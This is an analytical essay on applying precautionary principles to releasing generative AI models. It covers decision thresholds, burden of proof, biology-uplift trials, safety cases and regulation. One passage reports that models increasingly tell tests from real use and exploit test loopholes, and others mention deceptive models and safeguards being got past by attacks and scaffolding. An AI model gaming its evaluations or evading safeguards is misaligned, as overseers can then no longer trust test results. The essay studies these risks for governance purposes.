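Suppose that holding back a safe model causes a loss, D, of 1, and releasing a dangerous one causes a loss, H, of 50. Only the ratio of the two affects the decision. Holding the model back has the lower expected loss when the probability of danger is above 1/51, or about 2%. Suppose also that competent experts put that probability anywhere from 0.1% to 5%, with a best estimate of 1%. A regulator who uses the best estimate expects to lose 0.5 by releasing the model and 0.99 by holding it back, and so releases it. A regulator who uses the top of the range expects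 to lose 2.5 by releasing it and 0.95 by holding it back, and so holds it back.

These two regulators have read the same studies and accept the same range, best estimate and values for D and H. They disagree only about which number in the range to act on. Risk assessors often add safety margins, as the Code of Practice requires, so calling the first regulator risk-based and the second precautionary would oversimplify the difference. But regulation that scales duties to estimated risk tends to need a single working estimate, and precaution is largely a reason not to rely on one.

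The disagreement also disappears if the harm is small enough or large enough.

| H, if D = 1 | Cut-off | Decision at 1% | Decision at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | Release | Release |
| 50 | 2.0% | Release | Hold back |
| 200 | 0.5% | Hold back | Hold back |

With this range, the two regulators reach different decisions only if the harm from a dangerous release is between 19 and 99 times the loss from a needless restriction. For a model that might help someone start a pandemic, the harm could easily be thousands of times the loss, so even a regulator who is not especially cautious should hold back on a best estimate of 1%.

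The best estimate depends on how the regulator chooses to find the middle of the range. If the regulator treats every value from 0.1% to 5% as equally likely, the average is 2.55%, which is above the cut-off. If the regulator instead takes the midpoint in terms of multiples (0.7%, about seven times the bottom and a seventh of the top), the estimate falls below the cut-off and the model is released. The evidence does not show which midpoint is right. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the "tuxedo fallacy", the general mistake of treating a decision as if its odds were known, as they are in a casino, and so gaining an illusion of control.

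Using the top of the range has a different weakness. The top is the most worried competent expert's estimate, so adding someone even more worried to the panel could raise it from 5% to 10% without any new evidence. People would then argue about who counts as competent.

A regulator can also use both ends of the range. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) defends views that give worst cases more attention, but not exclusive attention. One simple way is to put some weight on the top of the range and the rest on the bottom. In the example, the regulator holds the model back if the top gets more than about 38% of the weight. There is no scientific way to choose the weight, but a regulator who has to publish it can't hide the choice inside a "best estimate".

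It is normal to give bad outcomes extra weight. Sunstein notes that most people would rather lose $20 for certain than face a 1% chance of losing $1,980, although the gamble costs slightly less on average. People buy insurance for much the same reason. Sunstein objects to turning this habit into a general rule.

### Sunstein's objection: precaution forbids every option

Sunstein defines the strong principle as requiring controls on any possible danger to people or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. He allows that the risk must meet some minimal standard of scientific plausibility. He objects that restrictions also create risks, many of them plausible, so the principle forbids both the activity and the restriction, along with every option in between.

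Precautions can create risks of their own. Long trials protect patients from bad medicines but also keep good medicines from people who need them. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. A stricter limit on arsenic in tap water can raise the price so much that households dig private wells, which may contain more arsenic than the tap water did. Precautions with generative AI can have similar effects. If a government keeps a model that is good at finding software flaws off the market, it takes a tool away from attackers and from the people who fix the flaws. A model that refuses every question about viruses will also refuse those from vaccine researchers.

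Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to give guidance only because people look at some of the risks and ignore the rest. They notice losses more than forgone gains, and new hazards more than familiar ones.

The philosopher of science Daniel Steel points out in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* that demanding more evidence before the principle applies isn't enough to remove the contradiction. It comes back whenever the harms of the precaution also meet the higher standard. Steel also rejects the suggestion that each precaution should be judged only against the danger it is meant to address. A surgeon who prescribes antibiotics is taking a precaution against infection, but nobody making policy on antibiotics could justify ignoring resistant bacteria.

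Randall replies that Sunstein has attacked a version of the precautionary principle that few people hold. The principle leads to paralysis only if any risk triggers it and the risks of acting and not acting are about equal. Most official wordings mention serious harm, and the European Environment Agency's case histories suggest that waiting has often been much worse than acting. This reply works well for the Rio Declaration but less well for the Wingspread statement, which dropped the requirement of serious harm. It is also of limited use for AI, because past cases such as asbestos and overfishing can't establish that waiting would also be worse than acting for language models.

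The rule based on D/(D + H) avoids paralysis because it picks the option with the smaller expected loss. An absolute rule against plausible serious harm cannot make that comparison. But the comparison depends on an accurate figure for D. Suppose the regulator counted lost sales but left out the harm from unpatched software, and D should have been 3. The cut-off then rises to 3/53, or 5.7%, and even the regulator who uses the top of the range releases the model. The paralysis objection therefore defeats absolute precaution but not comparative precaution, which requires regulators to count the harms of restriction properly. The size of those harms in practice is an empirical question.

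### Gardiner's conditions for guarding against the worst case

Some philosophers have tried to defend a precise precautionary rule by using *maximin*, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst result of holding the model back is a loss of 1, and the worst result of releasing it is a loss of 50, so a developer following maximin would hold it back, even if the probability of danger were one in a billion.

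That makes it a poor rule for general use. Imagine one option that yields either 7 or 6, depending on luck, and another that yields either 15 or 5. Maximin picks the first for the sake of a single point in the worst case. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore restricts it to cases that meet four conditions, which he adapts from John Rawls's theory of justice:

1. Nobody can estimate the probabilities, or the estimates are extremely unreliable.
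2. The people deciding care relatively little about what they could gain above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options have outcomes that are unacceptable.
4. The outcomes are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

Gardiner's rule supports a filter that stops a company's chatbot from giving step-by-step help with growing dangerous pathogens. The conditions fit reasonably well: nobody has a reliable probability for a biological attack, most users lose next to nothing if the chatbot refuses, a pandemic is unacceptable, and the mechanism is credible. The rule doesn't settle whether the company should withhold the whole model, because people care a great deal about what they could do with it, and so the second condition fails.

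Steel thinks this is typical. In his view, the conditions pick out easy decisions, where rival rules already agree, and give no direction in harder cases. Most real policy involves painful trade-offs, which is why critics call the restricted rule trivial. Steel also reads Gardiner as requiring certainty that the precaution will prevent the catastrophe. An AI company can rarely promise that, since a would-be attacker refused by one chatbot may find an open-weight model that helps. *There is no core to precaution* argues that Gardiner's rule fails to match people's intuitions even about the environmental cases he designed it for.

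Different rules for guarding against bad results can also lead to different choices. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson imagines a lake that seems to be dying. Adding iron acetate might save it, might be unnecessary because the lake will recover anyway, or might fail. If the death of the lake scores −12 and the chemical's side effects on animals score −5, the worst result of adding the chemical is −17 (a dead lake and sick animals) and the worst result of doing nothing is −12. Someone following maximin would therefore leave the lake alone. *Minimax regret* instead considers how much worse each choice could turn out than the best choice available in the same circumstances. Doing nothing could turn out 7 points worse and adding the chemical only 5, so someone following this rule would add it.

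Each rule has defenders who call it precautionary. AI developers face the lake problem whenever a safeguard has side effects and might not work, which is usually the case. Gardiner's conditions don't resolve this problem, because acting and not acting can each lead to an unacceptable outcome.

### Steel's proportionality and consistency

Steel keeps the principle general but makes its parts adjustable. Uncertainty alone must never be a reason for inaction in the face of a serious threat. Each application must also specify the harm, the level of knowledge and the precaution, and the precaution must be proportionate. Steel defines proportionality more exactly than most official texts do. *Consistency* means that the wording that supports a precaution must not also count against it. *Efficiency* means choosing the least costly precaution that meets the consistency requirement.

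To word the trigger, a regulator first sets a safety target and defines the harm as missing it, then looks for the least demanding standard of evidence that can be applied consistently. Suppose the target is that no public model should give a novice decisive help with a weapon that could kill thousands. The regulator might start with "if we cannot rule out that a model would lead to thousands of deaths, we restrict it". This standard cannot be applied consistently, because nobody can rule out that the restriction would also lead to thousands of deaths, perhaps by slowing the response to a natural epidemic.

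The regulator therefore tightens the standard of evidence, restricting a model if tests or precedents support a specific route from it to thousands of deaths. Evaluators may be able to show such a route through a biological weapon. If nobody can show that the restriction would also lead to thousands of deaths, the rule is consistent, because it doesn't forbid the restriction it requires. Filtering out dangerous biology is then more efficient than withdrawing the model, provided the filter meets the safety target. But if good evidence shows that the restriction would cause thousands of deaths, the regulator has to find a different precaution or start again.

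Steel's reply to Sunstein is better than Gardiner's because it still gives guidance in hard cases, but it depends heavily on words that he leaves vague. A review of his book *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes that he calls the effects of climate change catastrophic because many millions of people could suffer, but denies that a carbon tax costing 1% to 3.5% of world output by 2050 would be an economic catastrophe. Most readers will agree with both judgements, but the reviewer sees no stated basis for comparing a health catastrophe with an economic one, and the consistency test can't work without such a comparison. "Irreversible" is also vague, since Steel seems to use it for damage that takes a long time to repair, without saying how long.

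The reviewer also worries about counting the same harm two or three times. Steel wants precaution to influence how scientists weigh evidence, which decision rules governments allow, and how regulators apply them. For AI, that could mean that evaluators round a test result up, the company adds a safety margin to the rounded figure, and the regulator acts on the top of the resulting range. Each step might be reasonable, but the three margins together could block a model that none of the three parties would have blocked on its own. The simplest protection is for each of them to report the unadjusted figure as well.

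### The evidence dilemma

All of these rules assume that evidence will eventually arrive, but for generative AI it tends to arrive late. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, calls this the "evidence dilemma". Models improve quickly, while evidence about their risks is slow to emerge and hard to assess. According to the report, policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. The report deliberately recommends no policy, so it doesn't resolve the dilemma.

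Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests. A clean test result is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it used to be. If a precautionary rule applies only once testers have found a dangerous ability, a model that behaves differently under test may never trigger it. A rule that applies unless testers have ruled the ability out will instead cover more models, including some harmless ones.

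Specialists do not agree on how to turn test results into estimates of risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds no stable scientific consensus in the field and describes the methods for anticipating misuse as immature. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) notes that estimates for rare catastrophes may produce "a very broad plausible range" when a regulator wants a clear cutoff. It still recommends setting thresholds, with margins of safety, and aiming for "good, not perfect".

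The range may not even cover the right events. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, compare AI with medicines. Regulators who worry that a new drug will damage the liver already know what liver damage looks like and mainly need to find out how often the drug causes it. With the most advanced AI, nobody can list everything that might go wrong, so some of the probabilities can't be assigned to a definite event.

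Carpenter and colleagues propose a remedy based on terrorism insurance in the United States. A government programme asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb in Atlanta, specifying the street corner, the wind speed and the quantity of radioactive caesium. Under the proposal, one group would write AI disaster scenarios in similar detail while underwriters independently estimated their probability and cost. Decision-makers would combine the results, and the process would repeat. Carpenter and colleagues expect this to temper both overreaction and complacency, because some frightening stories look much less likely once somebody has to fill in every step. But underwriters with no past claims to go on would still be guessing, so the exercise might give a regulator a better-argued range of estimates without making it much narrower.

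### Opaque technology and public choice

Nakao (2025), in *Accountability of Generative AI*, doubts that assessing applications one by one can ever capture the whole risk. Even experts cannot fully trace why a generative model produces a particular output. If this proves unavoidable, Nakao argues, society can either prohibit the technology or use it as people use natural phenomena they don't completely understand. Nakao calls such technology "artificially created nature" and thinks the precautionary principle, which people developed for dealing with nature, should apply to it.

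The analogy leaves open how strict a precautionary duty should be. Nakao gives the example of a chemical plant, which should stop operating as soon as harmful changes appear nearby, even without proof of the cause. But a new medicine should stay off the market until trials have shown that it is safe. Society has not agreed whether generative AI is more like the plant or the medicine. Nuclear energy has basic agreements about management and waste as well as rules for particular uses, but Nakao sees no equivalent for generative AI.

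The AI Act partly addresses this criticism, because its separate rules for general-purpose models cover the model itself and not just each application. But the duty to assess systemic risk covers only the most capable models, and a less capable one can be just as opaque. Opacity alone is also a doubtful trigger. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone explained how it worked, and they had good evidence from patients about what it did. Opacity matters mostly because it widens the range of estimates. An engineer who understands a bridge can predict how it will carry an untested load, but no one can yet reliably predict how a language model will respond to an untested input.

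Nakao wants citizens to help decide which risks are acceptable, through consensus conferences, citizen juries or online platforms. To the objection that most people know little about the technology, Nakao replies that this is true of other sciences too. The D/(D + H) rule suggests a sensible way to divide the work. Specialists would estimate the probability of danger, while citizens would help judge whether a missed harm is 50 times as bad as a needless restriction, or 500 times. That judgement depends on values, on which a machine-learning researcher has no special authority. Raman and colleagues likewise want a range of interested groups to help set thresholds. Someone would still have to choose a jury's members and the scenarios it hears about, and those choices could easily bias the result.

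### "Could not rule out"

In 2025, some developers applied a precautionary trigger to their own models. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released new models with extra safeguards because pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4, although it had not established that the model had crossed the company's capability threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had clearly ruled this out for earlier models but concluded that it could no longer do so. The protections included tighter security for the model's weights and filters against a narrow class of weapons-related requests. In July, OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks by itself, as highly capable in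 biology as a precaution. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

The evidence behind such decisions is patchy. Carpenter and colleagues describe a 2024 exercise by the research organisation RAND in which teams of researchers played terrorists planning a biological attack. Access to a language model made little difference to their plans. That was reassuring about the models of the time, but it did not show whether the same teams would do better with later ones. A company testing a stronger model a year later could reasonably put the probability of danger anywhere in a wide range.

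Neither company withheld its model, and the worked example shows why people who disagree about precaution can still favour safeguards. Suppose that safeguards cause a loss of 0.1, through inconvenience and wrongly refused requests, and remove nine-tenths of the danger. At a 5% probability of danger, the expected loss is 0.35 for a release with safeguards, 0.95 for holding the model back and 2.5 for a release without safeguards. At 1%, the losses are 0.15, 0.99 and 0.5. The regulator who uses the best estimate and the one who uses the top of the range would therefore both choose a release with safeguards.

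The companies were nonetheless applying thresholds they had written themselves. Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated such safety frameworks in 2025 and that most such arrangements remain voluntary. A developer can therefore often change a trigger it finds inconvenient. The calculation also assumes, without verification, that the safeguards are effective. If they remove only a tenth of the danger, the expected loss from a safeguarded release at 5% is 2.35, and the more cautious regulator should again hold the model back.

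## What developers would have to prove before release

Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily added safeguards when their tests were inconclusive. A precautionary law would require evidence of safety before release. Its effect would depend on who must supply the evidence (the burden of proof) and how strong it must be (the standard of proof).

### How the burden of proof changes a decision

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners in a biology laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with hardly any laboratory experience attempted tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use. All of them could search the internet, and half could also use the leading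 AI models of the time, with the safety filters off. AI tools were blocked for the rest. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

Those figures provide little reassurance because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they later pooled all five tasks in the trial, they estimated that AI multiplied a beginner's chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62.

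Suppose a law keeps a model off the market if the model gives novices material help, defined as at least doubling their chance of success at such a task. If this trial is the only evidence about the model, fitting a log-normal curve (a bell curve for multiples) to the published range gives a roughly 13% probability of material help.

| Who bears the burden | Standard: more likely than not | Standard: 95% confidence |
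|---|---|---|
| Regulator must prove material help | 13%, not proved: release | 13%, not proved: release |
| Developer must prove there is none | 87%, proved: release | 87%, not proved: hold back |

On the same evidence, shifting the burden of proof turns a release into a refusal only under the demanding standard. The lenient standard requires just over half, so 87% meets it and the decision doesn't change. A promise to reverse the burden of proof therefore commits a government to very little unless it also sets the standard.

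The outcome also depends on how the law defines harm. A regulator bearing the burden of proof would win under the lenient standard if any help counted as harm, since Hong and colleagues put the probability of some benefit at 85.5%. If the law required at least a tripling of success, the developer would pass even the demanding test.

The burden of proof also affects who pays for better evidence. A developer that can sell its model until someone proves harm gains nothing from running a larger trial, whereas one that must prove safety cannot launch if its trial is inconclusive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, a trial would need roughly 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as Hong and colleagues had, and each person would spend about 150 hours in the laboratory. Such a trial would be expensive, though not for a company that spends billions on computing.

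### How medicines and chemicals reach the market

A company that wants to sell a new medicine throughout the European Union normally needs a regulator's approval first. It tests the substance in cells and animals, then asks permission to try it in people. A trial in a few dozen volunteers helps establish a tolerable dose, and one in a few hundred patients shows whether the medicine seems to work. A larger trial, often with thousands of patients, then compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment. Before this larger trial starts, the company writes down what it will measure and what would count as success.

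The company then sends its results to the European Medicines Agency, whose assessors can question the analysis and ask for more data. The agency recommends approval only if the medicine's benefits outweigh its risks for a named use, and the European Commission makes the formal decision. If the evidence is inconclusive, the medicine stays off the market. After approval, the company must keep reporting side effects and get permission for major changes.

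The EU's main chemicals law, the REACH regulation of 2006, has a rule headed "no data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency. Without a complete registration, nobody may make or sell the substance in those quantities. The registration describes the substance, its uses and its hazards, and the law requires more tests at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. From 10 tonnes, the company must also assess whether people can use the substance safely. Companies registering the same substance share data, partly to avoid repeating tests on animals.

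Under REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, the European Chemicals Agency checks every registration for completeness but examines only some in depth, and registering a substance doesn't certify it as safe. If the data are complete but inconclusive, the company can normally go on selling, and authorities who want to restrict the substance must show an unacceptable risk. Companies bear much more of the burden of proof for certain substances of very high concern, such as some that cause cancer. Once the EU puts one of these on its authorisation list, companies need permission for each use. An applicant must show that it controls the risk adequately or, failing that, that the benefits to society outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists.

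### What carries over to general-purpose models

An AI regulator could require developers to set their criteria for success before testing, as drug companies do, so that they cannot change them after seeing a bad result. It could also demand the raw results as well as a summary. Following the example of REACH's tonnage bands, it could ask for more evidence as a model becomes more widely used. Data sharing like REACH's could spare small developers from repeating costly trials.

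The comparison with drug approval fits less well when it comes to how people use a model. The medicines agency approves a drug for particular patients with a particular illness, and doctors who prescribe it for anything else do so "off-label". Almost everything people do with a general-purpose model would be off-label. A developer can test for foreseeable misuse, but Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

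AI regulators have no agreed measure of harm. In the United States, the aviation regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, and nuclear reactor designers must show that they expect damage to the core less than once in 10,000 years. Ziosi and colleagues find little research on equivalent measures for the most advanced AI. Loss of control over AI, for example, has no useful historical record. There is also no settled way to add up different risks, so experts disagree about whether one unacceptable risk should prevent the release of an otherwise safe model.

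Updates are a further problem because a developer may change a model's weights, filters and tools several times a year, whereas a pill approved this year will contain the same molecule in ten years. Even an unchanged model can gain abilities. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, describes how "agentic scaffolding", software that lets a model plan and use other tools, can raise its performance and even lead it to provide help it would otherwise refuse. Medicines regulation partly addresses the problem of updates by requiring companies to get approval for major changes but only to notify the authorities of minor ones. The Code of Practice's "similarly safe" exemption works in much the same way, except that the developer decides which changes are minor.

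### Affirmative safety

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes reversing the burden of proof for advanced AI. A regulator would list large-scale risks and set a maximum acceptable probability for each. The developer would then have to show that its activities keep every risk below its limit. The paper's illustrative limits are 1 in 100,000 for a major global security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock.

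A real rule would have to specify what the probability covers. If it is 1 in 100,000 per model and companies release 50 such models, the combined risk could reach about 1 in 2,000.

Wasil and colleagues would let developers use three kinds of technical evidence. Behavioural evidence comes from a model's outputs, including its responses to people trying to make it misbehave. Cognitive evidence concerns what happens inside the model. For example, a developer might have to identify the deceptive models in a batch that all behave identically. Developmental evidence comes from how the developer built the model, ideally with mathematical guarantees. When they wrote, research on model internals had produced no finding that could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument, and frontier systems had few formal guarantees. They would therefore also look at the company, including its security, safety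 culture and emergency plans.

Testing alone can't show that the probability of a catastrophe is as low as 1 in 100,000. To be 95% confident that something happens less than once in *n* attempts, a tester needs about 3*n* attempts in which it never happens, or 300,000 in this case. A developer could send 300,000 dangerous requests to a filter, but it can't observe that many real attempts by terrorists to make a weapon. So it has to break the claim into smaller claims that it can test, and argue that together they support the larger one.

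### Safety cases

What engineers call a safety case is an argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Sub-claims support that main claim, each with its own evidence, and the author explains why the evidence supports each sub-claim. A reviewer then looks for gaps in the argument.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the first formal safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. British law also requires them for offshore oil and gas installations, where the operator needs the regulator's acceptance before starting work. The approach suits complicated technology because the operator, who knows the system best, chooses how to argue that it is safe, and the regulator does not have to write detailed rules for every component.

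Safety cases can also become what engineers call "paper safety", documents that confirm what everyone already wanted to believe. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have revealed the danger, but the people who wrote the actual one had assumed from the start that an aircraft with decades of service was safe.

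Feakins and colleagues think that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without enough of the method. In other industries, engineers start the safety case when they start designing the system and maintain it until they retire the system. AI versions mostly argue that a finished model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, not because it didn't crash in testing. Applying this method to a language model would mean documenting choices such as whether to remove dangerous biology from the training data. This is sound advice, but language models are so opaque that good design records would prove less than they do for an aircraft.

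The reviewer's independence matters as much as the argument. Ziosi and colleagues describe "external" assessments in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope and could sometimes block publication of bad results. Assessors who see only a model's outputs also tend to miss risks they could detect with deeper access. Proposed remedies include pooled funding, having a regulator assign assessors in rotation, and a legal right to publish critical findings. Access is still disputed. In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), a transcript of a parliamentary hearing, the British MP Liam Byrne complains that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

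### A short safety case, with its weak points

Suppose the maker of Larch, the imaginary model used earlier to illustrate the AI Act, wants to show that Larch would not materially help a novice make a biological weapon. "Materially" again means at least doubling the novice's chance of success.

The developer first has to say what it is comparing Larch with. If it compares Larch with everything already available, including rival models, each new model may add little risk while the total risk keeps growing. Ten successive models that each raised a novice's chances by 20% would all pass the test, but together they would multiply those chances by about six. OpenAI's framework avoids this by using a fixed baseline. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's threshold as "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, relative to the tools available in 2021.

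The case could then rest on four sub-claims:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Ability: even without filters, Larch does not double a novice's success | Laboratory trials and computer-based tests | Trials are small and soon out of date |
| Safeguards: with filters on, novices cannot get the help they need | Attempts by hired testers to get round the filters | Attackers may be more persistent |
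| Practical skill: novices with good instructions still fail at the bench | Completion rates and expert judgement | The easiest route may need only basic skills |
| Upkeep: the other sub-claims stay true after release | Monitoring, and new tests after updates | New tools can add abilities |

The claim about ability is the weakest of the four. Early studies supported it. In an OpenAI evaluation with 100 participants, GPT-4 gave at most a mild improvement over the internet alone, too small to be statistically significant. Later evidence counts against it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as those with only the internet (95% range 2.6 to 6.9). The novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four problem sets that included an expert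 comparison. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites another study, in which models without safeguards gave substantial help with tasks that stand in for the steps of acquiring a biological weapon.

Zhang's result is consistent with the laboratory trial, because answering a question about an experiment is easier than carrying it out. Hong and colleagues found that people with AI got further through the procedures even when they didn't finish. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, presumably because a video can show how to handle a pipette.

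The trial also provides little evidence about current models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' conversations and found that the mid-2025 models had often recommended the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong method for joining them. A 2026 model recommended the right fragments and method. If Larch's maker cited the 2025 trial for a model released today, its evidence would be about an older model that gave worse advice.

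Users may also fail to get the best results a model can produce. Zhang reports that models working alone often did better than novices working with them. A trial with ordinary volunteers could therefore underestimate what a patient, well-trained attacker might achieve with the same model.

The safeguards sub-claim is also open to doubt. In Zhang's study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information with possible harmful uses, despite the models' safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from several leading companies. Neither result shows that a filter aimed only at weapons would fail, since much of the information in Zhang's study also has ordinary scientific uses. Larch's maker would need to have that particular filter tested by people with enough time and skill to break it.

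The low completion rates in the laboratory trial suggest that practical skill is a real barrier, but a bigger one for some tasks than others. More than half of the novices without AI kept human cells alive and growing, a task the researchers had expected to be hard to learn without a teacher. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) warn in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* against relying on inexperience for security, because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills.

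The three barriers are not independent. A much stronger model might know more biology, explain practical technique better and be harder to filter, so one change could weaken all three at once. This matters because a developer may argue that all three would have to fail before anyone came to harm. If each had a 1 in 10 chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be 1 in 1,000 if the failures were independent, but it could be as high as 1 in 10 if they were not. A reviewer should ask for evidence of independence before accepting the lower figure.

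### Can anyone prove a negative?

Developers can object that nobody can prove a model will never help a terrorist. However many tests it passes, a user may still find a new way to misuse it, so a law that demanded certainty would amount to a ban.

Lawmakers can demand a reasonable standard, as they already do for medicines. Regulators approve drugs that they know will seriously harm a few patients. In a "non-inferiority" trial, a company shows that its drug is not worse than the existing treatment by more than a margin fixed in advance. A regulator could similarly ask Larch's maker to show with 95% confidence that the model less than doubles a novice's success at a set of laboratory tasks. A large enough trial could support that negative claim.

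This reply works only for harms that the regulator can name. A developer can't test the claim that Larch will cause no disaster of any kind. Ziosi and colleagues point out that safety cases cannot rule out unknown risks, and that they lose value when the risks are numerous, ill-defined or hard to model. Relying on safety cases could create a false sense of safety. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whom Feakins and colleagues cite, would rather developers concentrate on collecting evidence, because he thinks arguing for safety harms their thinking.

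A clean record is also limited evidence of safety. Wasil and colleagues quote the physicist Richard Feynman on the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. Hot gas had eroded the seals in the shuttle's rockets on earlier flights without causing a disaster, which reassured managers. Feynman replied that the earlier successes did not guarantee future safety unless engineers completely understood the erosion. No developer understands a language model that well. Language models also face attackers who study the safeguards and change tactics, a problem that drug trials don't have.

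For the most extreme harms, even a reasonable standard is hard to define. Feakins and colleagues note that if a model has a negligible chance of causing human extinction, one could treat the severity as infinite, and then no probability would be low enough. The "as low as reasonably practicable" rule, which underpins British safety law, makes a decision possible. But it lets a developer release a model with a small risk of extinction on the ground that removing that risk would cost too much.

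### From disclosure to approval

Existing and proposed rules range from requiring developers to publish information to requiring them to get permission. The rules differ mainly in who judges the evidence and what happens when it is weak.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires little more than disclosure. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places its main duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises the assessment and any role outside evaluators played. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation if a developer breaks its own framework or makes false statements about catastrophic risk. But SB 53 sets no minimum level of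 safety, so a developer that published an alarming result could still release the model if its framework allowed it.

China's rules are closer to an approval system. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. In practice, companies do this before launch, and the regulator can test the service and ask for changes. The accompanying technical standard requires at least 90% of the model's answers to be acceptable in a sample of at least 1,000 test questions. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it ought to refuse, and it may refuse no more than 5% of a sample it ought to answer.

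China can set such exact numbers partly because it is measuring something easier. Reviewers can tell by reading an answer whether it contains forbidden content, including criticism of the state, but not whether it would help start a pandemic. The filing system shows that a government can check models before launch on a large scale, but it provides much less evidence that such checks would catch catastrophic risks. It also shows how easily a safety check can double as political censorship.

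Britain has no law on the safety of the most advanced models. Its AI Security Institute tests many of them, but only because developers cooperate. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published by the House of Commons in November, identifies ten gaps in the British system:

- definitions of acceptable harm and risk
- legal powers to get access to models
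- independent verification of safety claims
- controls on training, containment and internal use
- evidence of safety before release
- compulsory reporting of incidents
- powers to restrict or halt deployment
- safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse
- liability and redress
- protection for whistleblowers

A developer cannot prove that its model is safe enough until someone defines "enough", and its evidence is weak unless someone independent can inspect the model. The committee wants the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept, whereas the EU's Code of Practice leaves that decision to the developer. Twelve days after the report came out, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed four principles for international discussion. One was independent verification, perhaps by experts working inside AI companies, but he did not say that a developer that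 failed the check would have to hold its model back.

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for compulsory government testing before release "at the true frontier". Companies would still test their own models and qualified outsiders would assess them, with more scrutiny as the risk grew. Governments would set the safety standards and use the results to decide which models may be released and with which safeguards. Support from a large AI company is notable, although Microsoft could also afford compulsory testing more easily than a small competitor could.

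| Rule or proposal | Before release | Who judges | If the evidence is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Publish a framework and a risk summary | Developer | Release, if the developer's framework allows it |
| Code of Practice | Assess the risks and justify accepting them | Developer; AI Office can intervene | Developer applies its own criteria and safety margin |
| China's filing regime | Pass a security assessment and file | Regulator | Regulator can ask for changes |
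| Microsoft's proposal | Undergo government testing | Government | Conditions or limits |
| Affirmative safety | Show that each risk is below a set limit | Regulator | No release |

Compulsory testing does not by itself shift the burden of proof. If a government tests a model for a month and finds nothing conclusive, the law must still determine whether the model can go on sale. If inconclusive results block the sale, a safe model may stay off the market for a long time because the science needed to prove its safety doesn't yet exist.

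### Liability: proof after the harm

A government can also let developers release models freely and make them pay for damage. The burden of proof then matters in court, after someone has been harmed. Under ordinary negligence law, the victim has to show that the developer was careless and that the carelessness caused the injury.

The EU has eased this burden in its revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. Victims do not have to prove carelessness, but they must still show that the product was defective and caused their injury. A court will presume a defect if the company fails to disclose evidence as ordered. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely.

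But the directive also lets a company escape liability if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, unless a member state has removed this defence. Scientific uncertainty before release therefore protects the developer, whereas under affirmative safety it would have kept the model off the market.

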